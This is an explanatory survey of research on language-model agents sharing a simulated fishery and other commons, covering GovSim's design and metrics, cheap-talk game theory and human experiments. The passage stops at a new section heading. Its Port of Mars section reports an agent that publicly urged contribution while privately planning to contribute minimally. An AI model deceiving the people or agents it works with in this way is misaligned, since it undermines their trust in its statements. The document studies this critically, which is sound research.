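# Negotiation and Persuasion Among Language Model Agents That Share a Limited Resource

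## Shared resources, language model agents and the role of talk

A shared resource is a stock that many users can draw on, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. Fisheries, pastures, forests and groundwater are the usual examples, and economists call them common-pool resources. Many of them renew themselves, but only if users leave enough behind. Since 2024, researchers have put language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the role of fishermen and shepherds to see whether a group of them exhausts or sustains a simulated resource. The models can usually talk to one another freely, but they cannot hold one another to what they say. Much of the research is about whether this kind of talk prevents overuse.

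### The overuse problem

For example, five fishermen might share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish, where the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that maximum. If the fishermen take 50 tons in total from the full lake, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and the fishermen can repeat this indefinitely. Fifty tons is the sustainable limit, the most a group can take in one round without leaving less for the next. An equal share is 10 tons each.

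Suppose one of the five takes 20 tons while the other four keep to 10. The catch is 60 tons, 40 remain, and the next month opens with 80. To get the lake back to 100, the group must leave 50 tons in it, so it can take only 30 that month instead of 50. One member's extra 10 tons have reduced the group's next catch by 20. If all five cut back equally, each loses 4 tons, which leaves the one who overfished 6 ahead and the others 4 behind. All five have the same incentive to overfish. If they all act on it and take 20 tons each, the lake is empty after a month, and each has 20 tons instead of the 120 that a year of restraint would have brought.

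The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its best-known form in "The Tragedy of the Commons", an essay published in *Science* in 1968. His example was a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the proceeds but shares the damage from overgrazing with everybody else, so he adds another, and the other herdsmen do the same until the pasture is ruined. Hardin did not trust appeals to conscience, and he argued that a commons needed either private owners or coercion that its users had agreed to.

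Many communities have done better than that. In *Beyond Markets and States*, her Nobel lecture in economics, Elinor Ostrom (2009) cited large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world that challenge the presumption that governments always protect such resources better than the users do. She also reported that simply letting people talk reduced overharvesting and raised their joint earnings, contrary to the predictions of game theory.

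Hardin's herdsmen have no conversation and no rules, whereas the communities in her field cases that manage a forest or a canal for generations tend to have boundaries, monitors and penalties as well as meetings. Their success is therefore weak evidence that talk alone is enough. The finding about communication is more direct evidence on that question.

### Some terms

In this literature, an agent is a language model run in a loop with instructions, a memory and a set of permitted actions. The messages agents exchange are mostly cheap talk, meaning that they are not binding and that sending them does not itself change anyone's payoff. For example, an agent that promises to catch 10 tons can catch 20 without violating the simulation's rules. An agent defects when it takes more than the agreement or the common good allows for its own gain. A sanction is a penalty, such as a fine or a smaller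 quota, that the group or its rules impose on a member who takes too much.

In a social dilemma, each party gains by defecting, but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. In a coordination game, each wants to do its part provided the others do theirs, as when drivers settle on one side of the road. A driver who announces "I will keep left" has no motive to do otherwise, so other drivers can believe it. A fisherman in a dilemma wants the others to hold back whether or not he intends to, so his promise to hold back is less credible. Fishing a lake for one last month is plainly a dilemma. Over many years it may come closer to a coordination game, since someone who cares about later catches can do best by holding back, provided his neighbours do too and would stop holding back if he did. Game theorists have worked out when cheap talk can be credible in each case.

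### The GovSim fishery

Many of the experiments with language models use or adapt a single simulation. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. Its fishery is the lake described above. The five agents have the names John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke and are normally five copies of the same model. The lake starts with 100 tons, and a run lasts at most 12 months. Each month goes as follows:

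1. Each agent privately chooses how much to catch, and the program carries out all five choices at once. If they add up to more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish unit by unit at random until none remain.
2. A "mayor", who is part of the program and not an agent, announces what each of the five caught.
3. The agents talk in a group chat, in ordinary language. Whoever speaks also decides whether the conversation is over and, if not, who goes next.
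4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons it collapses, and nobody can catch anything more.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) re-ran the fishery with old and new models in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. They list a cap of ten steps on each conversation.

Talk can affect the next catch only through the agents' memories. After the chat, each agent receives a prompt to write down anything it needs to remember for planning, and it is shown these notes later. One sample note in the GovSim paper records that the community agreed on a maximum of 10 tons per person. The program itself does not store or enforce the agreement.

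The instructions tell every agent that a ton of fish earns a thousand dollars and that its goal is to optimize its income "in the long run over many months". They do not mention that the run stops after the twelfth month. An agent that does not know which month is the last cannot plan to empty the lake that month, which removes one familiar reason to defect.

GovSim has two other settings with the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds send flocks to a pasture of 100 hectares, and each flock eats one hectare of grass a month. In the other, factory owners share a river, and each pallet of widgets they make pollutes 1 percent of its water.

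The sustainable limit changes with the stock. Piatti and colleagues define it as the largest catch *x* for which 2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*, where *h* is the stock at the start of the month. This is half the stock, so the limit is 50 tons when the lake is full and 40 tons, or 8 per agent, when it holds 80. A fixed quota that is slightly too high can empty the lake within months. If the five agents agree on 12 tons each, they take 60 in the first month and the lake recovers to 80. They take 60 again and it recovers to only 40, which is less than their quota for the third month.

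### How GovSim scores a run

Piatti and colleagues use several measures because a group can do well on one and badly on another.

- Survival time is the number of months the stock stays above 5 tons, with a maximum of 12. The survival rate is the share of runs that reach 12.
- Gain is what an agent catches over the whole run. The published tables average it over the five agents, so a group that takes exactly the limit every month scores 120 tons.
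- Efficiency is the group's total catch as a share of the 600 tons that twelve months at the limit would yield. Agents that are too timid can keep the lake alive and still score poorly here.
- Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 100 percent when all five catch the same amount and, in a group of five, 20 percent when one agent catches everything.
- Over-usage is the percentage of individual catches that go above the limit.

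The last of these, over-usage, must compare each agent's catch with an equal share of the group's limit, or 10 tons each from a full lake, although the paper's formula uses the limit defined for the whole group. Read literally, the formula would not count an agent that took 40 tons from a full lake as overusing it. Because two agents cannot both take more than half the lake in the same month, at most one catch in five could count, and over-usage could never pass 20 percent. Yet Piatti and colleagues report 31.67 percent for groups of GPT-4o agents that could not talk and still kept the fishery alive for the full year. In the replication by Curvo and colleagues, five GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each and scored 100 percent.

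The original figures have a further problem for very short runs. Piatti and colleagues report an over-usage of 35.71 percent, with no variation between runs, for groups of Claude 3 Haiku agents that emptied the lake in the first month. Each of those runs had only five catches, so the percentage should be a multiple of 20. The printed figure equals five fourteenths, so the calculation probably divided by something other than the number of catches. For Llama-3-70B, another model whose groups collapsed almost at once, the original paper reports 39 percent and the replication reports 100 percent. Comparing over-usage across the two papers would be a mistake for runs like these. The measure also ignores how far an agent exceeds its share, so catches of 11 tons and 60 tons from a full lake count the same.

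### Two features of the design

The agents fish before they first talk, so if each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty before anyone can propose a limit. Curvo and colleagues attribute the runs that end within a month or two mainly to this early overfishing. A survival time of one month therefore measures how a model acts on its own reading of the rules. It provides no evidence about whether conversation helps, even if the agents were allowed to talk.

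The agents also read in the rules that they can use the monthly chat to "negotiate and persuade" the others and so influence what they do next month. Piatti and colleagues took care to avoid wording that would prime the models to be cooperative or greedy, and they did not recommend a particular catch. But because the rules mention persuasion, finding it in the transcripts does not show that models turn to it unprompted. The only worked example in the rules is one of restraint, in which the five agents catch 30 tons out of 90 and the lake is full the next month.

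### Three questions about talk

Asking whether talk works combines three questions that can have different answers: whether the agents can reach an agreement, whether the agreement changes how much of the resource they take, and whether they keep to it when they would gain by breaking it.

Curvo and colleagues print a conversation from a run with four agents running on DeepSeek-V3 and one, Luke, running on the weaker GPT-4o-mini. In the first month, Luke caught 20 tons and the others caught 10 each. John asked Luke about his catch in the chat, Luke suggested that they set a limit, and Kate proposed 10 tons per person. The others agreed. The next month, Luke and three others caught 10 tons each, and Emma caught 6.

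It was the wrong agreement, however. Kate had reasoned that 10 tons each would leave 50 in the lake, which would double to 100. That is true of a full lake, but after the first month's 60 tons this one had recovered only to 80, and the sustainable catch was 8 tons each. The five took 46 tons between them, 34 remained, and the third month opened with 68. Everybody had kept the promise and the lake had shrunk all the same. (Groups with this mix of models did go on to last all twelve months. Curvo and colleagues note that the stronger agents cut their catches further when the stock required it.)

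It is harder to tell whether Luke would have kept to 10 tons if 20 had clearly been better for him. He is instructed to seek long-run income, the mayor announces every catch, and an agent that accepts Kate's arithmetic has little reason to take more. An experiment on promise-breaking, where an agent publicly announces one action and chooses another, has to give the agent a reason to break its promise. One way is to give it a goal that the others do not share. Another is to let it cheat unseen. In GovSim, the experimenter can do this by turning off the announcement of individual catches, so that agents can learn what the others took only from what the others say.

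## What game theory says about promises to harvest less

A fisherman gives up nothing by promising to catch only 10 tons, so the others have to judge the promise by what he stands to gain if they believe it. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject two views they found among economists: that such promises are worthless, and that people who can talk will reliably reach an efficient outcome. Listeners act on what they hear, so if the speaker's interests are close enough to theirs, misleading them hurts the speaker too.

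### Talk about facts

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models talk about facts that only the speaker knows. A sender who knows the facts sends a message, and a receiver acts on it. In their model, when the two have somewhat different interests, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

Suppose one fisherman has measured the stock and the others know only that it could be anything from 0 to 100 tons, with every amount equally likely. He wants them to fish more cautiously than they would choose to, as if the lake held 10 tons less than it does. If they believed his figure, he would understate the stock by 10 tons. They would expect this and add 10 back, so he would understate it by 20, and so on, which means they can't believe any exact figure he gives.

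A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose he says only whether the stock is above or below 70 tons, and the others act on the average of the range he reports, 85 tons or 35. If the lake holds 80, he wants them to think it holds 70, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so he truthfully says "above". If it holds 60, he wants them to think 50, so he truthfully says "below". The dividing line is 70 because at that point he wants them to think 60, which is midway between 35 and 85. The more cautious he wants them to be, the higher the line has to be. If he wants them to underestimate the lake by 25 tons, the line reaches 100 and he can tell them nothing. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that messages can carry more information when preferences are more similar.

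Even where honest talk is possible, there is always a Nash equilibrium in which everybody ignores it. (In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices.) A speaker whom nobody listens to may as well babble, which gives nobody a reason to start listening. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd among people who share a language. Listeners normally start from what the words usually mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

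In GovSim, all five agents know how much fish the lake holds. The main thing an agent could hide is its own past catch, and only when the mayor does not announce it. Most of the talk that matters is about what the agents will do next.

### Talk about intentions

Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to a statement of intent. The statement is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listeners believed it, and *self-signaling* if the speaker wants listeners to believe it only when it is true. For example, a driver's statement "I will keep left" passes both tests.

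In a prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-person social dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both. Farrell and Rabin's version is a joint project, with Susan's payoff first in each cell and Roberto's second:

| | Roberto works hard | Roberto slacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan works hard** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Susan slacks** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Susan earns one point more by slacking, whatever Roberto does. Even if she promises to work hard and he believes her, she has no reason to do it. She would like him to work hard whether or not she plans to work hard herself. Roberto has no reason to respond to her promise, because he does better by slacking even if she is certain to work.

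A stag hunt is different. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and rabbits, which either can catch alone:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

In this game, it is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt rabbits. A promise by Artemis to hunt stag is self-committing, because if she thinks Calliope believes her, she expects 9 from keeping it and 8 from breaking it.

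The game theorist Robert Aumann objected that this is not enough. In *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), he pointed out that Artemis wants Calliope to hunt stag even when Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, because Artemis then earns 8 instead of 7. She would therefore promise to hunt stag whether or not she meant to do it. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

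Farrell and Rabin thought this argument had merit but suspected that talk would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested this with students in Barcelona, who played for money with anonymous, changing partners. One member of each pair could first send a slip of paper stating their intended action. In three versions of the stag hunt, both players chose the better but riskier action 86 percent of the time with the slips, and between 13 and 21 percent of the time without them. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79 percent of the slips announced cooperation, but only 10 percent of the choices were cooperative. Aumann's logic therefore did not predict how these people behaved, although the difference between the two games mattered a great deal.

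Charness also had some senders choose their action before they wrote the slip, and the messages then helped much less. In GovSim, the agents talk first and choose next month's catch afterwards, which is the order in which messages helped more. Whether any of this carries over to these agents has to be tested. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) note in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* that neither the theory nor the experiments with people settle what to expect from language models.

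A stag hunt is harder with more players. *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) defines the game for any number of players as a choice between a safe action and a risky one whose payoff rises as more players take it. With the payoffs above, Artemis should hunt stag only if she thinks Calliope is at least 7/8 likely to do the same. If the hunt needed five people who decided independently, each of the other four would have to be about 97 percent likely to hunt stag.

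### What repetition changes

Susan and Roberto have more possible strategies if they share a project every week. Suppose each works hard until the other slacks, then slacks for good. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one point received next week. Working hard forever is worth 7/(1 − δ). Slacking now brings 8 points this week and 6 in every later week, which is worth 8 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Working hard is at least as good whenever δ is 1/2 or more. The threat of retaliation then makes the dilemma more like a stag hunt, because mutual effort and permanent slacking are both equilibria.

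A repeated game usually has far more than two equilibria. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) starts from a standard result called the folk theorem, which says that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold that player down to. On the lake, patient fishermen could sustain 10 tons each, or 14 tons for one and 9 for each of the rest, or they could empty the lake at once. They cannot work out from the payoffs alone which of these to expect.

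Talk can help here, even though it isn't binding. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to select among equilibria. The paper presents a game of conquest for language model agents in which no rule enforces agreements, and the only penalty for betrayal is how the other players react.

Farrell and Rabin discuss the same problem in a cartel. One of two competing firms says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine," meaning that each will hold back until the other cheats. If both are patient enough, this is an equilibrium, so the proposal is self-committing. It is not self-signaling, because a firm that plans to cheat would also want its rival to cut back. Farrell and Rabin still doubt that such invitations are harmless, and note that antitrust law discourages them.

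### The fish war

In a lake, unlike a weekly project, this month's choices change how many fish are available next month. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) analyses two countries that fish the same waters. In its model, each country responds to the size of the stock and ignores the other's past behaviour, so neither can threaten to retaliate.

*Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand* (Masoudi and Santugini, 2014) gives the formulas. If the countries leave a stock of *y*, it grows to *y*^α by the next period, where α is between 0 and 1, so an unfished stock settles at 1. Each country values its catch logarithmically, so every doubling is worth the same to it. Two rival countries each take a share (1 − αδ)/(2 − αδ) of the stock. If they managed it jointly, they would take a share 1 − αδ in total.

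With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the rivals together take 71 percent of the stock every period, against 55 percent under joint management. The stock settles at 0.29 under rivalry and 0.45 under joint management. The jointly managed stock is so much larger that taking a smaller share of it still yields a catch about 20 percent bigger. Each rival knows this, but half the benefit of any fish it spares goes to the other.

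Competition can lead to extinction, not just a small stock. *Fishing is not an easy game* (Da Costa, 2025) analyses a game in which the remaining fish multiply by a constant factor. If they double, as in GovSim but without a maximum, two rivals drive the stock towards extinction when their discount factor is between 1/2 and 2/3, although joint managers with the same preferences would let it grow. Extending the derivation to five rivals raises the upper limit to 5/6.

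In Levhari and Mirman's model, promises serve no purpose because neither country reacts to what the other did. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, let the countries respond to each other's past actions. They can then sustain an agreement by threatening to go back to competing as before if either violates it, and Cave found that such threats can leave both better off.

### Grabbing the whole lake

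Suppose the five agents in the GovSim fishery have agreed to catch 10 tons each, and one considers taking the 60 tons left after the other four catch their share. It would get 60 tons now and nothing afterwards, instead of 10 a month, so it gains only if fewer than six months remain, counting the current one. If the agent discounts the future, holding back forever is worth 10/(1 − δ), where δ is the monthly discount factor. This is less than 60 only if δ is below 5/6. Believing that the game has a one-in-six chance of ending each month has the same effect as a discount factor of 5/6.

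The figures below compare holding to 10 tons with emptying the lake in the first month, over a year. The first figure is one agent's total catch in tons, and the second is the catch of each of the other four.

| | The other four hold to 10 | The other four empty the lake |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent holds to 10** | 120, 120 | 10, 22.5 |
| **One agent empties the lake** | 60, 10 | 20, 20 |

This is a stag hunt. In the ordering that Lorè and colleagues use, mutual cooperation yields the most, followed by exploiting the others, mutual defection, and being exploited. A promise to take 10 tons is self-committing, because if the others believe it, the agent gets 120 tons by keeping it and 60 by breaking it. Aumann's objection still applies, since an agent that means to empty the lake would rather the others hold back (60 tons) than join in (20). But the promise requires much less trust than it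 did between the hunters. If the other four all act alike, holding back is the better choice when the chance that they hold back exceeds 1/7.

If the agents know which month is the last, restraint is no longer an equilibrium. No agent gains by leaving fish in the lake in the last month. A ton left in the water the month before grows to at most two tons, which five agents share, so the agent that left it gets back at most 0.4 tons. It does better to take the ton at once, whatever the others do. With two months left, the fishery is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 30 tons if all take 10 and then divide the full lake, and 20 if all empty it immediately, but an agent that empties it while the others take 10 gets 60. If everyone expects the lake to be emptied a month early, the same reasoning applies to the month before that, and so on back to the first. GovSim's agents are not told when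 the game ends, so this argument does not apply to them and restraint can be an equilibrium.

Agents may be unlikely to hold back even when cooperation is possible. In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) rebuilt the fishery as an exact mathematical game and let simple learning programs play it. The programs were not language models and could not talk. Each adjusted its catch by trial and error to increase its own income, with a discount factor of 0.9, which is above 5/6. After a million training steps, five such learners asked for an average of 48 tons each from a full lake and emptied it in the first month. An agent gains nothing by holding back when the others fish this way.

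Bharadwaj and colleagues got learners to settle on 10 tons each by having each one look for the catch that would be best for it if all five took the same amount, rather than the catch that was best given what the others did. During training, the learners also used a shared random seed so that they all tried the same catch at the same time. The method works without conversation, but it assumes that everybody uses it, and an agent that learns this way does not detect or punish a defector.

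### A small breach

Grabbing the whole lake carries its own penalty, because there are no fish left afterwards. A smaller breach does not, and it is much more tempting. Take the earlier case again, in which one agent caught 20 tons instead of 10 and the second month opened with a stock of 80. What the breaker gains depends on how the group responds:

| Response from the second month | Stock at the start of months 1 to 5 | Breaker's catch in four months | Catch of each other agent |
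|---|---|---|---|
| No breach took place | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 40 | 40 |
| All take 6 once, then 10 | 100, 80, 100, 100, 100 | 46 | 36 |
| All take 8 | 100, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 44 | 34 |
| All go back to 10 | 100, 80, 60, 20, 0 | 44 | 34 |
| All empty the lake | 100, 80, 0, 0, 0 | 36 | 26 |
| Breaker takes nothing for two months | 100, 80, 100, 100, 100 | 30 | 40 |

If all five cut back equally, the breaker ends up 6 tons ahead and each of the others 4 behind, a loss of 10 for the group. Even a patient agent is tempted, because gaining 10 tons now and giving up only 4 next month is worthwhile at any discount factor. But if each of the five did this once, in turn, each would gain 6 tons from its own breach and lose 16 to the others', ending up 10 tons worse off.

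If everyone goes back to the agreed 10 tons, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80, then 60, then 20. The lake is empty in month four, even though nobody has broken the agreement since the first month. Kate's proposal in the transcript that Curvo and colleagues printed had this flaw.

If each agent takes 8 tons a month, the sustainable limit for a stock of 80, the stock stays at 80 and each agent catches 2 tons less than before in every later month. If they each take 6 tons for one month instead, each catches another 2 tons less that month but makes up the difference the next month, when they can all take 10 again.

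So even agents that fully intend to cooperate must talk to each other to agree on a limit and to revise it when the stock changes. They also need to talk to repair a breach, by deciding how far to cut back and whose harvests should shrink. A group could be good at setting limits but poor at repairing breaches.

### Why forgiveness is a problem

The group could try to prevent breaches by threatening to empty the lake after any violation. An agent that expected this would not take the extra 10 tons if it cared about more than the next month or two. But if an agent took them anyway, emptying a lake of 80 tons would give each agent 16 tons and then nothing, whereas cutting back would give each 6 tons and then 10 a month. With more than two months still to come, all five would rather forgive the breach. If they can talk, they probably will, and the threat won't deter an agent that foresees this.

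Farrell and Maskin identified this weakness in agreements between two players. If the players can renegotiate after a violation, they will not carry out a punishment that hurts them both, so the threat of it cannot support cooperation. Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it never prescribes a course of play that is strictly worse for both players than another course in the same agreement. Talking therefore helps players reach a good agreement but also helps them avoid enforcing it.

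The remedy is a punishment that the injured party doesn't want to cancel. In a prisoner's dilemma, the cheat can be punished by having to cooperate for a time while the other player defects. With Farrell and Maskin's payoffs, the punisher then earns 3 a round instead of the usual 2, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. Sufficiently patient players can sustain full cooperation this way. Some games have no such punishment, and Farrell and Maskin showed that no cooperative agreement survives renegotiation in a variant of rock-paper-scissors. Cave found that some agreements in the fish war do survive renegotiation, although repeated or severe defections limit how much cooperation remains possible.

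The last row of the table shows a penance of this kind, in which the breaker takes nothing for two months. The other four take an average of 7.5 tons each in the first month, which is the most they can take if the lake is to refill, and 12.5 tons each in the second. By then they have caught exactly what they would have caught without the breach, and the breaker has borne the whole loss of 10 tons. This penance deters a breach if the monthly discount factor δ satisfies δ + δ² ≥ 1, which means δ must be above about 0.62.

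The breaker also has to be willing to serve the penance, because nothing in GovSim's rules stops it from fishing. At the start of the second month, it could take the 50 tons that the others leave and empty the lake. Waiting is the better choice if its discount factor is above about 0.85, so serving the penance takes slightly more patience than keeping the agreement.

The others need to know who took the extra fish and to resist appeals to share the burden. Over the four months, the breaker gets 46 tons if it persuades them to cut back equally and 30 if it does not. The 16-ton difference comes out of the other four's catches, 4 tons from each.

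## What experiments with people show about talk and restraint

People playing for money often hold back if they can talk to one another, even in games whose last round they know in advance, where promises to hold back should in theory change nothing. The best-known experiments on this, reported in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992), compared groups that could talk, groups whose members could fine one another, and groups that could do both.

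### Covenants and swords

*Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) describes a design in which eight people each received either 10 or 25 tokens a round. They could put each token into a safe investment with a fixed return or into a shared resource, where the return per token fell as the group put more in. The group gained most from the resource when members put in 36 tokens in total. In the Nash equilibrium, each player puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the group gets only 39 percent of the possible gain. The resource did not shrink from one round to the next, so overuse reduced only that round's earnings.

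The results below are for players with 25 tokens. The experimenters did not enforce any agreement, and each player decided privately.

| Condition | Share of the possible gain | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| A discussion before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fines, no talk | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, fines imposed by the experimenter | 85% | 67% |
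| One discussion, fines adopted by vote | 93% | 90% |

Talk more than doubled the gain. Repeated discussions helped further, cutting the defection rate from 25 percent with one discussion to 13 percent. Fines without talk left players worse off than no fines at all, because they spent so much on punishing one another. In groups that talked and then voted for fines, the defection rate was 4 percent, but groups that chose fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

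Players with 10 tokens did much better than players with 25. They reached 99 percent of the possible gain with repeated discussions and 34 percent without talk. Ostrom compares the players with 10 tokens to farmers who cut trees with handsaws, and the players with 25 to farmers with chain saws.

The figures Ostrom gives imply that the group's gain is proportional to *X*(72 − *X*), where *X* is the number of tokens in the resource. Suppose the group agrees on 36, an average of 4.5 each. A member who puts in 10 instead of 4.5 makes 1.9 times as much from the resource, and the group still gets 98 percent of the possible gain. A member with 25 tokens can put in 20, which makes 2.5 times as much as putting in 4.5 and cuts the group's gain to 81 percent of what is possible. The small endowment therefore limited both the temptation to defect and the damage from it. GovSim has no such limit, since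 one agent can try to catch all the fish in the lake.

### How large the effect is

Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, reviewed 35 years of published experiments on prisoner's dilemmas. Pure self-interest usually failed to predict what people did, and its predictions were worst for the effect of language. Economists often summarize the finding this way: cooperation rises by about 40 percentage points when people can meet and talk.

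Balliet (2010) combined 45 estimates from experiments on social dilemmas and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation on average (*d* = 1.01). The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but 0.46 for written messages. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who talks face to face cooperates more than about 89 percent of people who cannot communicate. For written messages the figure is about 68 percent. Communication also helped more in larger groups.

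Language model agents exchange text, so the figure for written messages is the fairer comparison. But that figure averages many kinds of games and messages, and some experiments with free written chat found large effects.

### A resource that grows back

In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010), Janssen, Holahan and colleagues used a resource that renews itself. Five people collected tokens in real time from a shared computer grid, which started with 210 tokens worth 2 cents each. New tokens grew only next to existing ones, so a cleared grid stayed empty. A group that grabbed everything at once collected little more than 210 tokens in a four-minute period. If the group kept the grid about half full and cleared it just before the end, it could expect about 665.

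The experiment had 165 participants in 33 groups. Each group played three periods with text chat, punishment or both, and three periods with neither. To punish someone, a player could pay one token to take two from them.

Groups that started without chat or punishment emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and even faster in the next two periods. Chat slowed them down and raised their earnings. Groups often agreed to collect nothing for a set time, a useful rule because anyone looking at the screen can see a violation. When groups could punish but not chat, they collected fewer tokens than before, even without counting the cost of punishing.

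Groups that had chatted in the first three periods kept earning about as much after the chat ended. Groups that could also punish did worse afterwards if they had used punishment. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues suggest that punishing people weakened the agreements.

In a later experiment with the same kind of grid, *The effect of constrained communication and limited information*, Janssen, Tyson and Lee (2014) studied 44 groups of five and found that the benefit of chat fades. Some groups could chat for four minutes before each period. Others could chat only during the harvest, so they had to stop collecting tokens to type.

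In five groups that could see the whole grid and chat beforehand, the average harvest rose from 271 tokens a period without chat to 480 with it. Costly chat also helped. All twelve groups that gained it halfway through harvested more afterwards, by between 4 and 61 percent, and nine of the ten groups that lost it halfway harvested less. Across all the treatments, groups that lost chat earned significantly less. The decline was often only partial, though, and groups that had had free chat and a full view of the grid still harvested much more than groups that had not yet talked.

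### Unequal users

The players in these experiments were in nearly identical positions, which made it easy to agree on equal shares. *Covenants before the swords* (Nikiforakis and Noussair, 2020) studied groups whose members benefited unequally from cooperation. In such groups, the contributions that maximize total earnings may lead to an unfair split.

Most groups that could talk reached an agreement, and the threat of punishment discouraged members from breaking it. Members kept their promises, but most agreements aimed at equality, so the groups earned substantially less than they could have. Groups that could punish before they could talk built up a history of sanctions and were then less likely to reach an agreement.

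### Why talk helps, and whether the reasons apply to agents

Learning the best strategy from each other is evidently not enough to explain why talk helps people show restraint, at least in a game where the best total stays the same every round. Ostrom describes a 1995 experiment in which Moir simply told the players which joint strategy would earn the group the most. They changed their behaviour in the next round but then went back to overusing the resource. An earlier experiment on contributions to a common fund also found that this information did not help.

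Talk also lets people make commitments. Economists have proposed that people keep promises because they would feel guilty about disappointing someone who relied on them, or because they dislike breaking their word. Either motive could explain why most players in Ostrom's experiments kept agreements even though nobody could tell who had broken one.

Repeated talk lets players express disapproval. Ostrom's players knew when the group had put in too many tokens, and at the next meeting they could scold the defector without knowing who it was. This may partly explain why repeated discussions worked better than a single one, although they also let players renew their promises.

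Conversation may also make people feel like members of a group. Janssen, Tyson and Lee reasoned that if talk worked only by building group identity or teaching the strategy, its benefits should last after it ended. The drop in earnings suggests that people also need to hear commitments and norms repeated, though a feeling of group membership could fade too. The messages offer only modest support for the importance of commitments and norms. The more successful groups often combined commitments with statements about what everyone should do, but no type of message reliably predicted improvement. The group that improved most sent only 14 messages in three periods, including "SHARE!" and "same plan".

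Some of this could work for agents that have no reputation outside the game, because an agent can learn a quota from another agent and write it in its notes even if it doesn't care what the others think of it. It can also learn a wrong quota, as Kate's group did.

Commitment is less certain, because a language model may not have anything like guilt. A model trained on human writing and then trained to be honest might still tend to keep its word. Agents in GovSim also have a practical reason to keep their word, since the others see every catch and can respond. If catches were secret, this reason would largely disappear, but a habit of keeping promises should remain.

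Disapproval probably has less force among agents than among students, who may meet again on campus after scolding each other face to face. Agents face no such embarrassment once a run ends. A rebuke could still work as a warning that the others are about to stop limiting what they take. Group identity is particularly hard to detect in these simulations because the five agents are usually copies of one model and may act alike without any sense of belonging together.

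Moir's experiment suggests a way to separate these explanations. If researchers tell agents the sustainable limit in advance and conversation still improves restraint, the improvement can't come only from agents working out the limit together.

### Port of Mars

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) compared language models with people in Port of Mars, a game about a settlement that must maintain its shared infrastructure. The settlement's health starts at 100 and falls by 25 each round. Each of the five players has 10 units of time a round to spend on repairs, which restore one point of health per unit, or on earning personal points. Some "dirty" cards give a player points at the expense of the settlement. If the settlement's health reaches zero, everybody loses. Otherwise the player with the most points wins.

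The players must therefore spend an average of 5 units each to offset normal wear, and more when random events do damage. The game tests whether players contribute to a shared resource, so defecting means giving too little rather than taking too much.

All five players ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. To compare them with people, Slumbers and colleagues gave them persona prompts based on four cultural outlooks that an earlier study had measured in human players. The four groups of agents ranked in the same order as the human groups in how often they used dirty cards, but with only four groups, a random ordering would match one time in 24. Other results fit less well. Spending on repairs hardly differed between the human groups, while agents with communitarian personas spent about twice as much as those with individualist ones. The prompts seem to have made the agents exaggerate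 the differences between the human groups.

In the test of communication, the five agents had personas ranging from competitive to altruistic. The settlement survived in 81 percent of games when the agents held a planning meeting each round and in 71 percent when they did not. The meetings raised spending on repairs, which the agents often discussed, but had less effect on dirty cards, which they rarely mentioned. The survival rate with meetings was well above the rate in recent online games with people.

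The model wrote the whole meeting in a single call, with every player's personality in the prompt, and then summarized it for each player. No agent chose its own words or could hide its personality from the model writing the others' lines, so this result does not show the effect of five agents negotiating. Slumbers and colleagues also had no transcripts of human games, so they could not check whether the meetings resembled human conversation.

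The same problem affects their examples of deceptive leadership. In one game, the most competitive player led the group and told the others, "we need to prioritize the Port's survival first", while privately planning to contribute as little as it safely could. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that such leaders use cheap talk to get the others to contribute. But one of the sample answers in the instructions for the planning step contained nearly the same sentences as this plan, including the decision to "contribute minimally". The model may have been copying the sample, so the contrast between its words and its plan is weak evidence that it set out to deceive anyone.

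### AI assistants that try to change what people give

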